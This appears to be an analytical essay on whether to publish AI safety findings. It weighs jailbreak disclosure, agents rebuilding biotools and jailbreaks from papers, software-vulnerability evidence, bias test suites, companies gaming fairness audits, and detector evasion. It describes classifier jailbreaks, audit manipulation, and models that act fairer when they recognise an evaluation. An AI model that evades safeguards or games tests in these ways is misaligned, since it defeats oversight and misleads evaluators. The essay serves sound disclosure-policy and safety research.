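*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI gave the two affected companies at least six weeks' notice before publication, and that both reproduced the attack with AISI's help and began working on countermeasures. The published version explains the main idea but leaves out the code, the successful attack text and some details of the method.

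To check whether leaving these out made a difference, the researchers also watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper. They concluded that succeeding against a real system would take substantial further research. AISI adds that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. This is unusually good evidence about *p*<sub>1</sub>, because most people who withhold details never find out how hard those details are to reconstruct. The evidence would be stronger if the paper reported how many engineers took part and how far each got.

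Davies and colleagues give several reasons for publishing at all. They argue that the attack exploits a basic property of classifiers, so developers can't remove it with a single patch, and people who use classifiers for other purposes need to know about it too. They think the central idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring something similar. They also want developers to look for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each one separately, because this attack is much easier to spot that way.

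The claim that capable attackers are already close implies that *p*<sub>0</sub> is high. It may well be right, but it's a judgement by the people who wanted to publish, and they offer no observations of attackers to support it. Without a patch, waiting for a complete fix could delay publication indefinitely, but *T* is also longer, so attackers have more time to use whatever they learn. The strongest part of the case for publication is probably the combination of withheld details and a defence that developers can adopt. If a reader needs weeks of skilled work to reproduce the attack and a developer needs less time to start monitoring for it, publication may do little harm.

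That comparison depends on how long the skilled work takes, and the engineers AISI watched were human.

### Rebuilding biological tools

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision. If an agent can turn a paper into a working program in an afternoon, withholding the program protects much less than it used to. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents could also help people get round safeguards by building or modifying harmful biological tools.

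*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can rebuild such tools from published descriptions. The researchers come from AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. AISI presented the work on its blog on 26 October 2026 as a test of managed access, the practice of giving a sensitive tool only to approved users. A developer who manages access may still publish a paper about the tool, and if an agent can rebuild the tool from that paper, people the developer would have turned away can get it too.

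The test used three tools. One was a closed-source program for designing molecules, which the researchers don't name. ProteinMPNN proposes sequences for a protein of a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures. The agents received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the original paper. They had 12 hours on a single graphics processor and no internet access. The researchers ran four agents, gave each three attempts under each condition, and scored the rebuilt tool's performance on one main measure as a percentage of the original's. The table gives averages across the four agents.

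| Tool | Score with abstract only | Score with full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source molecular design tool | 100.9% | 99.8% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | No clear success | No clear success | $31.24 |

The high scores for the molecular design tool don't show whether the rebuilt program designs useful molecules, because the main measure was only whether the molecules were chemically valid, which left hardly any room to do badly or well. The ProteinMPNN result is more informative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched the released tool on average when it had only the abstract, and reached 109.5% of the tool's score with the full paper. Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't claim that Claude built a better tool, since it was aiming at that one score and the original developers weren't.

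With RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores by looking up known protein structures instead of generating new ones. Two attempts by Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% of the original's score, but almost none of the proteins they generated contained beta sheets, one of the main structures in natural proteins. The time limit may have been part of the problem, since the original developers' training code scored zero when the researchers ran it under the same limit.

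For a developer deciding how much to publish, the most relevant comparison is between the abstract and the full paper. The full paper added only 7.7 percentage points over the abstract for ProteinMPNN and nothing for the molecular design tool. But the agents may have seen ProteinMPNN's paper and code during training. An AI judge found at least suggestive signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts on that tool. So the small difference might mean that the details weren't very useful, or that the agents already knew them. If the agents already knew them, withholding the details of a new tool could still make it much harder to rebuild.

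The researchers also supplied the training data, which an attacker would normally have to find. They suggest controlling access to data as one way to reduce misuse. This seems promising for the most dangerous biological tools, whose data may be much harder to replace than their code.

### Rebuilding jailbreaks

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on AI safety papers. It describes a system of agents that reads a jailbreak paper, writes code for the attack, and checks the code against the paper. The system reproduced 30 published attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, without anyone writing code by hand. The average success rate across these attacks was within 0.3 percentage points of the average in the original papers. Individual success rates differed from the originals by an average of 5.7 points, with some higher and others lower.

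The agents could read the original code for 22 of the attacks and built the other eight from the papers' text alone. Those eight succeeded in about 86% of cases on average, compared with 90% in the papers that introduced them. Withholding the code therefore gave almost no protection, at least once agents like these existed.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the text alone and once with the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The code added about five points for two of the simpler attacks and nearly 49 for the most complicated. The researchers had chosen some of the five because their reproductions had improved so much on the original results, so the average difference of 20 points is probably larger than usual. Still, the results suggest withholding code can be worthwhile when an attack has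 many parts that the paper doesn't fully explain.

Most of the matched tests used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are old models and much easier targets than the classifier systems in AISI's study. When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against the more recent GPT-5.1, the average success rate was 29.5%. Six attacks never worked, and one worked 94% of the time. So an attack that can be quickly turned from a paper into a program may still not work on a current system. But the agents in this study ran on models from late 2025, and agents on newer models would probably be faster and need less help from the code.

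Agents might also use a description of a defence to find a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025) tests whether language models can break published defences for image classifiers by themselves. It describes this as hard for models at the time but not out of reach. The task suits agents partly because a program can check success by counting how many pictures the classifier gets wrong, so no expert has to judge each attempt.

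AISI's February attack falls between these cases. AISI deliberately left gaps in the paper, and human engineers found them hard to fill. Fang and colleagues mostly worked from papers that were meant to be reproducible. None of these studies gave an agent a deliberately incomplete paper about an attack on a strong, current safeguard, so it isn't clear whether "several weeks" would now be a few days, or whether an agent would get stuck in the same places as a person.

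### From success rates to misuse

All of these studies measure success in a test. They don't count the people who tried an attack after reading about it or measure the harm those people did, and none of them compares real misuse before and after a publication. A developer therefore has to guess *N* and *H*, even with good estimates of the two probabilities.

Developers of hosted chatbots have some of the missing data. They could search their logs for a particular jailbreak and count the accounts that used it in the months before and after its publication. But once a developer knows what the jailbreak looks like, its monitors will catch more of it, so the number of detected cases could rise even if use stayed the same. Running the new monitor over any old conversations the developer has kept would partly correct for this. The developer would also need to separate researchers trying the jailbreak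 out of curiosity from people who intend harm, which is hard to do from a log. Attackers who moved to an open-weight model wouldn't appear in the logs.

The probabilities are easier to measure before publication. A developer could give a draft paper to one group of testers and withhold it from another group with similar skills, then ask both to attack the same safeguard with the same budget. The group without the paper would provide an estimate of *p*<sub>0</sub>. AISI did something like the other half of this experiment when it watched engineers work from the public paper. Similar experiments already exist in software security. *MobileCybench* (2026), for example, has the same coding agents attack 13 mobile apps with and without the source code to measure how much the code helps.

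The comparison may also be affordable with coding agents. At $13 to $31 per attempt, as in the study of biological tools, twenty attempts with the draft and twenty without would cost roughly $500 to $1,250. If eight attempts succeeded with the draft and one without, the estimated difference would be 35 percentage points, and the developer would have good reason to remove something from the draft and run the test again. But with only twenty attempts on each side, a difference of one or two successes could easily be chance.

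The developer would also have to use agents that don't refuse the task, since an attacker can pick whichever agent cooperates. Muthupandiyan and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because it refused to rebuild the biological tools, but the other four agents did the work. Two of those, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, are open-weight models, so an attacker could keep using them even if their developers objected.

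Even a careful test measures only what today's agents can do with the draft. The paper will still be available when better agents appear, so *p*<sub>1</sub> may rise long after the decision to publish. If a reader needs only several weeks of engineering to build a working attack, the developer should use those weeks to prepare a defence, and shouldn't assume that the next reader will need as long.

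## How much defenders and the public gain

Defenders read publications too, and if they make better use of one than attackers do, total harm falls even though some attackers benefit. AI researchers argued about this in 2019 in the case of GPT-2, a text generator, and both sides took much of their reasoning from software security.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the trained weights of the larger versions. It feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news stories. It released the model in stages, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the program's maker before telling the public.

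*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how critics of OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could do the same. One of them pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software vulnerability, while OpenAI was waiting several months. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a model in full, he said that such models were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them to guard against misuse.

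OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse up to then. People later used OpenAI's much more capable models in covert influence campaigns. The episode doesn't settle the argument, because the fear of misuse may have been exaggerated, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused GPT-2 without anyone noticing. Machine-written reviews, for example, are hard to count.

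### What the balance depends on

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a piece of knowledge is more useful for attacking or for defending. To judge how much it helps attackers, they first ask whether attackers would have discovered it themselves or heard it from each other anyway. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every team could use it, and they want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for setting a norm, but a single team that withholds a result protects nobody if a rival publishes it the next week.

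Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some never see scientific papers or can't follow them, and an attack may require equipment or skills that a paper doesn't provide. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. For example, a description of a detector can show them what to avoid. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the middle range of ability, where attackers gain most from publication. The zone depends on what is published. A new insight helps highly skilled people, code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

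A warning helps defenders a lot if a system could have many hidden faults and they don't know where to look, but it helps little if there is only one obvious way to misuse the technology. The benefit also depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Software does well on the last two points. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering does worse still, because a published centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb without helping other countries protect themselves from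 it.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison with software

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI can imitate people, so it often exploits ordinary social habits. They mention criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is a useful habit, and a software patch can't remove it.

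They also doubt that detecting AI activity will solve the problem. Researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study such articles found that those that had already passed a detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector was retrained on many of them. A detector that works may still be impractical. Catching the fake executive would have meant monitoring telephone calls and sometimes flagging real people.

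They also doubt whether defenders need the publication. Defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, so they are more likely than attackers to make the same discovery themselves.

The conclusion covers only deliberate misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and letting outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so a publication that slightly increases misuse could still be worthwhile.

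### Hosted safeguards and downloadable models

Shevlane and Dafoe mostly considered research that gives people a new ability, such as imitating a voice. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a flaw in a product, and the developer of a hosted chatbot can fix it centrally, so distributing the fix poses little difficulty.

But a private report to the developer may then be enough. Publishing the weakness helps further if the developer is slow to fix it, if other companies' models share it, or if outsiders might think of a better fix.

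There is also less reason to doubt detection for a hosted chatbot, because the developer can keep its detector on its own servers and ban people who probe it. Both measures would have made AISI's automated attack much harder.

Developers also cannot count on finding every weakness themselves. OpenAI has far more resources than most outside testers, but it was AISI that found the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

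Attackers may gain little from a published jailbreak for an open-weight model, even though the developer can't repair downloaded copies the way it could patch a software flaw. Bowen and colleagues used models from Meta's Llama 3 family that someone had retrained to be helpful without refusing. These refused far fewer requests and kept their accuracy on questions about hazardous chemistry. Anyone who can retrain a model like this, or find a retrained copy, doesn't need a jailbreak, so publishing one mainly helps people who can do neither.

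Publication can still help businesses that build products on open-weight models. These businesses are numerous and scattered, like the software users in Swire's model, and many have nobody to test an AI model for them. When an evaluation reveals a weakness, they can add a filter or choose a different model. They may need only a reliable failure rate to decide, not the jailbreak itself.

### What happened after software flaws became public

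Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra have measured some of these effects for software flaws. *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016), their post for the LSE's business blog, describes a study of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws that discoverers made public immediately with flaws that discoverers first reported privately. The total number of attacks was about the same, but attacks started and ended sooner after immediate publication.

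Ransbotham and Mitra think attacks ended sooner because defenders installed countermeasures faster. This is plausible, but nobody assigned flaws to the two groups at random, so differences between the flaws may explain some of the result. In the underlying paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), they also found that immediate publication spread attacks to more of the firms and had a greater effect when many other flaws were coming out. They suggest that attackers may choose periods when security staff are busy.

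For AI, the study is most relevant to weaknesses that many organisations have to fix separately. With a hosted chatbot, publication can speed up only one organisation's fix. A developer already working on ten jailbreaks might still have reason to worry about the publication of an eleventh.

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched old download records from 11 million computers to find the first appearance of files that antivirus software later identified as malicious. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Nobody had previously known about the early attacks on 11 of these flaws.

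Most of the early attacks were small, with 15 of the 18 flaws affecting fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the researchers recorded between 183 and 85,000 more variants of malicious files a day. Apparently, a few attackers used the flaws quietly for months, and many others copied them once the flaws were public.

These numbers count different malicious files rather than victims, and some files may be repackaged copies of the same attack. The study also had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret. The numbers therefore don't measure the harm of disclosure, but two warnings from the study apply to AI. Publication can greatly increase the number of people who use an attack, and a developer can't conclude that there are no attacks just because it hasn't heard of any.

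More recent figures suggest that early exploitation is still common. According to data from the security company VulnCheck, cited in Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics*, 28.96% of the known exploited flaws in the 2025 data showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. For the rest, the first evidence came later, though some earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

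Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, separated the effect of announcing a flaw from that of releasing a patch. On average, secret flaws and published but unpatched flaws both attracted fewer attacks than patched ones. When a vendor patched a secret flaw, attacks rose sharply and then gradually declined, probably because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed, then attack customers who haven't installed the patch.

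That problem is much smaller for a hosted chatbot, because users never receive the old or the new classifier. They may notice that a jailbreak has stopped working, but by then they can no longer use it. The problem is worse for an open-weight model, because attackers can compare the new version with the old one, and people may keep using old copies for years.

Nandkumar and colleagues also found that attacks on secret flaws increased slowly until the flaws were published and then fell rapidly, which is hard to reconcile with the surge after publication that Bilge and Dumitras recorded. The two studies used different data and measured different things, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how much publishing a jailbreak would change the number of attacks.

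### Whether publicity speeds up repairs

A main argument for publication is that vendors repair flaws faster when customers know about them. Ashish Arora and three colleagues studied this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using flaws from 2001 to 2003 in the US National Vulnerability Database. A blogger re-analysed their public data in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (Shape of Code, 2016).

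In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than privately reported ones. The blogger suspected this was because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, they concluded that patches took 35% longer after private disclosure. In a later version of the analysis, the figure was 63%.

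Neither figure deserves much weight. The blogger called the first model's quality very poor and gave no margin of error. The interpretation of the 35% may also be backwards. This type of model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive coefficient normally means an earlier patch. The 35% comes from a positive average coefficient for private disclosure, which would mean that privately disclosed flaws were patched sooner, unless the variable's label is wrong. At average severity, the estimated effect changes direction between 2001 and 2003.

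The effect of threatening publication is also hard to measure. A vendor that receives a private report often knows that the researcher may publish later, so the threat may already have sped up repairs in the private group. A fairer test would randomly assign some vendors a fixed deadline and others none. The same test would work for AI developers. Their repairs involve retraining models and checking that the models don't refuse too many harmless requests, so developers could respond to pressure quite differently from software vendors twenty years ago.

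### What the public loses under secrecy

Besides speeding up repair, publication helps customers and governments, who need to know whether a developer's claims are true. Bowen and colleagues reviewed the reports that companies published with their models in 2024 and found large gaps. Google wrote that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models but didn't give a rate. Anthropic tested the dangerous abilities of a "low-refusal" version of Claude without explaining how often it still refused. The report on DeepSeek-V3 contained no safety evaluation. Readers couldn't tell from these documents which safeguards worked.

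Secrecy can also hide flaws in a test. In its cybersecurity evaluation of Llama 3, Meta described some tests as "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues noticed that the models still refused requests. Refusals lower a model's score regardless of its ability, so such a test can make a capable model look harmless. Outsiders could spot this because Meta had published enough about the tests. If it had published only a conclusion, the mistake might have remained in the company's risk assessment.

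Companies may also repeat each other's mistakes, though nobody can count the ones they keep secret. AISI's automated attack worked against classifiers from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows that different companies' classifiers can share a weakness.

But people don't always learn from published mistakes. Seven years after the re-tests of image classifiers, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that language-model defences still failed against adaptive attacks. Publication probably helps more when buyers or regulators ask whether a developer has acted on the findings.

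### Results before and after safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) and the longer paper behind it, Bowen and colleagues compare four models from 2024 to illustrate their case for reporting results both with and without safeguards.

The researchers didn't have versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions test potentially hazardous knowledge but are harmless enough that the models almost never refused them. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. They used another AI model to judge whether each answer complied.

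| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A report that gives both ability and refusal figures lets a regulator see that o1 was more capable than Claude and Gemini, and would therefore be more dangerous if someone bypassed its safeguards or stole its weights. Ability figures alone would make o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous, while refusal figures alone would make o1 look as safe as Claude and Gemini.

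To illustrate how a regulator might use the results, Bowen and colleagues set limits of 60% for ability and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary. GPT-4o exceeded both. If the ability limit were 80% instead, all four models might be suitable for release, though GPT-4o's safeguards would still need work.

The study also used only 39 dangerous requests, which makes its rates uncertain. A model that complied with six of them has a measured rate of 15%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 30%. So the study is good evidence that GPT-4o complied more often than the other models, but weak evidence that the others were below the 20% limit. Readers can work this out because the researchers published the number of requests, and they couldn't have done so from the percentage alone.

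Reporting both figures helps attackers a little, because it shows them which model is most worth attacking. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies at least publish whether a model has crossed a set level of dangerous ability. When a company gives sensitive details only to a government institute, they want the institute to publish a summary. The public would then have to trust the institute, which, unlike the company, has no financial interest in the product.

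### A break-even comparison

The earlier formula for the attackers' gain can be extended to include faster repairs. Suppose a researcher has privately told a developer about a jailbreak. Without publicity, the developer takes *T*<sub>0</sub> months to fix it. With publicity, it takes *T*<sub>1</sub> months, but attackers succeed more often in the meantime. The expected harm is:

If the researcher keeps quiet: *p*<sub>0</sub> × *N* × *H* × *T*<sub>0</sub>

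If the researcher publishes: *p*<sub>1</sub> × *N* × *H* × *T*<sub>1</sub>

Publishing does less harm than not publishing when it speeds up the repair by a larger factor than it raises the attackers' chance of success, or when *p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>0</sub> < *T*<sub>0</sub>/*T*<sub>1</sub>. The number of attackers and the harm per success cancel out as long as publication doesn't change them.

In the invented example of the easily rediscovered jailbreak, the 200 attackers have a monthly success rate of 45% without publication and 50% with it. If publicity also cuts the repair time from six months to two, attackers still gain 20 extra successes before the repair, but defenders prevent the 360 that would have followed in the next four months (45% × 200 × 4). Publication therefore prevents 340 successes overall, worth $340,000 at $1,000 each.

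Each row after the first changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Successes if kept private | Successes if published | Privacy becomes better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 200 | – |
| Only 1% of attackers succeed a month without publication | 12 | 200 | This chance is below about 17% |
| The developer fixes the flaw in two months anyway | 180 | 200 | A private repair takes less than about 2.2 months |
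| Publicity raises the number of attackers to 600 | 540 | 600 | Publicity brings the total above 540 |

Any of the three changes reverses the answer. The largest reversal comes from changing the chance that attackers would have succeeded without the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a similar result from Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel, who found that whether governments should publish information terrorists could use depends on how likely the terrorists are to have it already and how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses.

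For an open-weight model, publicity can't shorten the life of copies that people have already downloaded. By this measure, publishing a jailbreak for such a model does harm if it helps attackers at all. Only benefits that the formula leaves out could then justify publication, such as helping businesses choose a safer model or the developer improve the next one.

The researcher can also publish the safeguard's failure rate without the jailbreak method. Suppose attackers have only a 1% monthly chance of finding the jailbreak, and publishing the failure rate raises it to 1.5%. Publication then does less harm than withholding the result, as long as it cuts the time to repair from six months to under four.

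## What tests of bias and truthfulness give away

People who might misuse published tests of bias and truthfulness, or public tools that recognise machine-written text, are more likely to want to keep a hateful post online or pass off a chatbot's essay as their own than to build a weapon. Sometimes the company being tested misuses a test to get a better result than it deserves. Most misusers already have some access to the system, so the harm from publication depends on how much it adds to what they could learn by using the system.

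### How evaluators measure and reduce bias

The simplest method uses paired prompts that differ only in the group they name. An evaluator asks a chatbot to assess the same job application twice, once from "Mary" and once from "John", and repeats this with many applications. Because nothing else changes, a consistent difference in the assessments must come from the name.

Auditors of systems that make decisions about people often compare the rate of favourable decisions for each group. If a bank's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the demographic parity gap is 10 percentage points. The gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, since the applicants may differ in income or debts, but it helps auditors decide what to investigate.

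Evaluators can test a model for stereotypes by asking ambiguous questions. For example, they might describe a grandmother and her grandson in a phone shop and ask which of them had trouble with the new phone. The story doesn't give enough information to decide, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that names the grandmother much more often than the grandson is relying on a stereotype.

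Toxicity scores come from a classifier that rates how abusive a text is. Perspective, a filter made by Google's Jigsaw unit, gives percentages for attributes such as "toxicity" and "identity attack". An evaluator can have a language model write thousands of passages and count how many score above a cutoff, though the classifier's mistakes affect the count.

To reduce bias, developers filter hateful text out of the training data or block answers that score too high for hatefulness. They also train models further on examples of the behaviour they want. Filtering can do harm if it removes complaints about abuse along with the abuse.

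### Test suites for hate-speech filters

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a published suite of 3,728 short test sentences for hate-speech filters, is a clear example of that problem. The researchers chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate. The suite covers 18 kinds of hateful sentence and 11 kinds of harmless sentence that resemble them. The researchers made most of the sentences by filling templates with the names of seven groups, and five annotators checked each sentence.

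They ran the suite on two commercial filters, Perspective and SiftNinja, and on two of their own. They built their own filters from BERT, an older language model, and trained each on a different collection of labelled tweets. The table gives the share of sentences each filter classified correctly.

| Kind of sentence | Perspective | SiftNinja | BERT filter A | BERT filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
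| Explicit hatred of a group | 98.6% | 7.9% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| Hate with altered spelling (five kinds) | 68–89% | 0–23% | 44–70% | 38–59% |
| Harmless: rejecting a hateful idea | 3.8% | 96.2% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| Harmless: quoting hate to condemn it | 15.6% | 79.8% | 26.6% | 32.9% |
| All sentences | 76.6% | 33.2% | 63.2% | 60.2% |

A person who wanted to spread hatred could learn from these results that abuse with altered spelling got past Perspective more often than plain abuse did. Publication saves them only a little time, because they could learn the same thing by posting abuse and seeing what stayed up. Röttger and colleagues had no inside access to the commercial filters and sent their sentences as ordinary registered users. Someone who posts abuse doesn't need annotators either, because they already know whether their own posts are abusive. The parts of the suite that took the most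 work, such as the harmless look-alikes and the checked labels, mainly help people who repair filters.

The same results show whom the filters fail. On sentences that differed only in the group named, BERT filter A was right 34.9% of the time for women and between 69% and 74% of the time for the other six groups. Filter B was least accurate on sentences naming disabled people, at 37.1%. The two filters share a design, so the difference probably comes from their training data. A developer who saw only the overall accuracy would have missed this difference. Perspective treated all seven groups alike, but it classified as hateful 84% of the sentences that quoted hate in order to condemn it. If a platform deleted everything such a filter flagged, people who quoted abuse when answering it would often lose their posts.

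Röttger and colleagues suggest training filters on more sentences of the kinds they get wrong, which developers can do only once they know which kinds those are. Their paper warns of only one misuse, that researchers might claim too much from a good score. Their results date from December 2020 and January 2021, so today's filters may do better. The original suite is only in English, but *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages, with 27 kinds of test in each except Mandarin, which has 25.

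### Companies that recognise the auditor

A company may recognise an auditor's questions and behave well only on those, and changing a few answers can be enough to pass. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the example of an audit with 400 questions, 200 about each of two groups. Changing one answer moves that group's rate by half a percentage point, so a company that exceeds the permitted gap between the groups by one point can pass by changing two answers.

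Larger gaps are also easy to hide. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, simulated audits of models that predicted employment from US census data and of models that recognised features such as smiles in celebrity photographs. The simulated company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. It used four published methods for making models fairer, but only when answering the auditor's questions, so its customers' results did not change.

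An auditor can try to catch this by collecting reference data, meaning cases whose correct answers it knows, and checking whether the company's answers differ too much from the correct ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this fails if the company knows the reference data, because it can then always find answers that look both fair and honest. They therefore tell regulators not to rely on public datasets. Even when the auditor had private data and asked up to 5,000 questions, the company could hide some unfairness in three of their four settings. The exception was recognising smiles, an easy task on which good models make few mistakes, so altered answers stand out.

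*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor whose only source is an interface the company provides for audits can't detect manipulated answers if they meet the fairness threshold. The auditor needs another view of the system, such as the answers that ordinary customers get.

A dispute about Meta suggests that the danger isn't only theoretical, though it concerned scam ads rather than bias. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in its public Ad Library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. This removed some real scams, but it also made the results that Meta believed regulators were viewing look cleaner. A Meta spokesperson rejected this account and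 said the removals were genuine enforcement (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Meta could see the regulators' searches without anyone publishing them, because they were typed into its own library. A company that hosts the system being audited can usually see the auditor's queries in this way. Publication matters when the company couldn't otherwise tell the auditor from a customer. An auditor who publishes the questions beforehand, or reuses published ones, shows the company which cases to behave well on. The auditor can still publish the method, the definition of fairness and the result.

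Godinot and colleagues propose a way to hide the questions even from the company that answers them. The company commits to its answers on a larger set of cases, say 2,000. The auditor then retrieves 400 of those answers with a cryptographic technique that prevents the company from learning which ones. To cheat, the company has to alter answers throughout the set.

To catch cheating, the auditor includes a few cases whose genuine answers it already knows. Suppose it includes five, and the company has a 20% chance of recognizing each one and leaving its answer unchanged. In the ordinary audit, the company needed to change only two answers, so the auditor has about a 2% chance of catching it. With hidden questions, the researchers' formula implies that the company must change about 220 of the 2,000 answers, which raises the auditor's chance to 37%. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because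 the formula uses a cautious statistical bound and the company might need fewer changes.

In tests on three real datasets, hiding the questions often roughly doubled the chance of detecting manipulation. It helped little on a collection of social media posts in which the smaller group made up only 8% of the data, and the auditor rarely detected manipulation there even with 50 known cases. Still, the auditor's random selection works like a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because the auditor can draw a new one for each audit.

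Language models may recognise a test even when no company has cheated. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models often can, and provides a way to measure how recognisable a benchmark is. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers added a note to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the measured bias, with reductions in almost all the models shown. This bias came from the models' own values, not from hostility to a group, and without the note most models gave little sign of noticing the test. Still, a bias benchmark that models do recognise could make them look fairer than they are. Publishing a benchmark may make it easier to recognise by putting it into training data, but neither study isolates that effect.

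### Turning a harm score into a target

A developer can reduce a model's toxicity by rewarding answers with low toxicity scores during training. Someone else could use the same scoring method to make a model more toxic by rewarding high-scoring answers.

Research on detectors of AI-written text suggests how well a model can learn to satisfy a score. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues, who trained a text generator to evade such detectors and measured the effect by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human one. An AUROC of 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. The training reduced AUROC by an average of 70.4% across several datasets. Since AUROC can't start above 100%, the average after training was below 30%, so the detectors usually gave the human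 text the higher "machine" score. Training the generator more aggressively to evade detectors could make its text worse.

The experiment measured evasion, not hatred, but a misuser could train a model to raise a toxicity score in much the same way. They would need a model they can retrain and a great many scores. Any registered user could get scores from Perspective, so the misuse wouldn't depend on publishing the classifier. Publishing it would remove any limit on the number of queries, which is a reason to host a classifier instead of releasing its weights. But even hosting wouldn't achieve much, because the two collections of tweets used to build the BERT filters contain over 6,000 hateful tweets and are widely used by hate-speech researchers. A misuser could use data like that to build a rough score or to train a model directly.

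A toxicity score is also a poor guide for somebody who wants to do harm. Perspective gave high scores to many harmless sentences, so a model trained to maximise its score might learn to repeat alarming words instead of writing effective propaganda. A filter is also most likely to block the text it scores highest. A propagandist would therefore want harmful text with a low score, and would need some other way to judge the harm.

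### TruthfulQA after publication

Developers who use truthfulness benchmarks endanger them more than deceivers do. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, that some people would answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. Because a model can therefore score well on truthfulness by declining to answer, the benchmark also measures whether answers are informative.

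The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers had expected something like this if models learn falsehoods by imitating text from the web, since larger models imitate that text better, including its common mistakes. They concluded that making models larger was a less promising way to improve truthfulness than changing how developers train them. Other researchers could check that conclusion on their own models because the questions were public.

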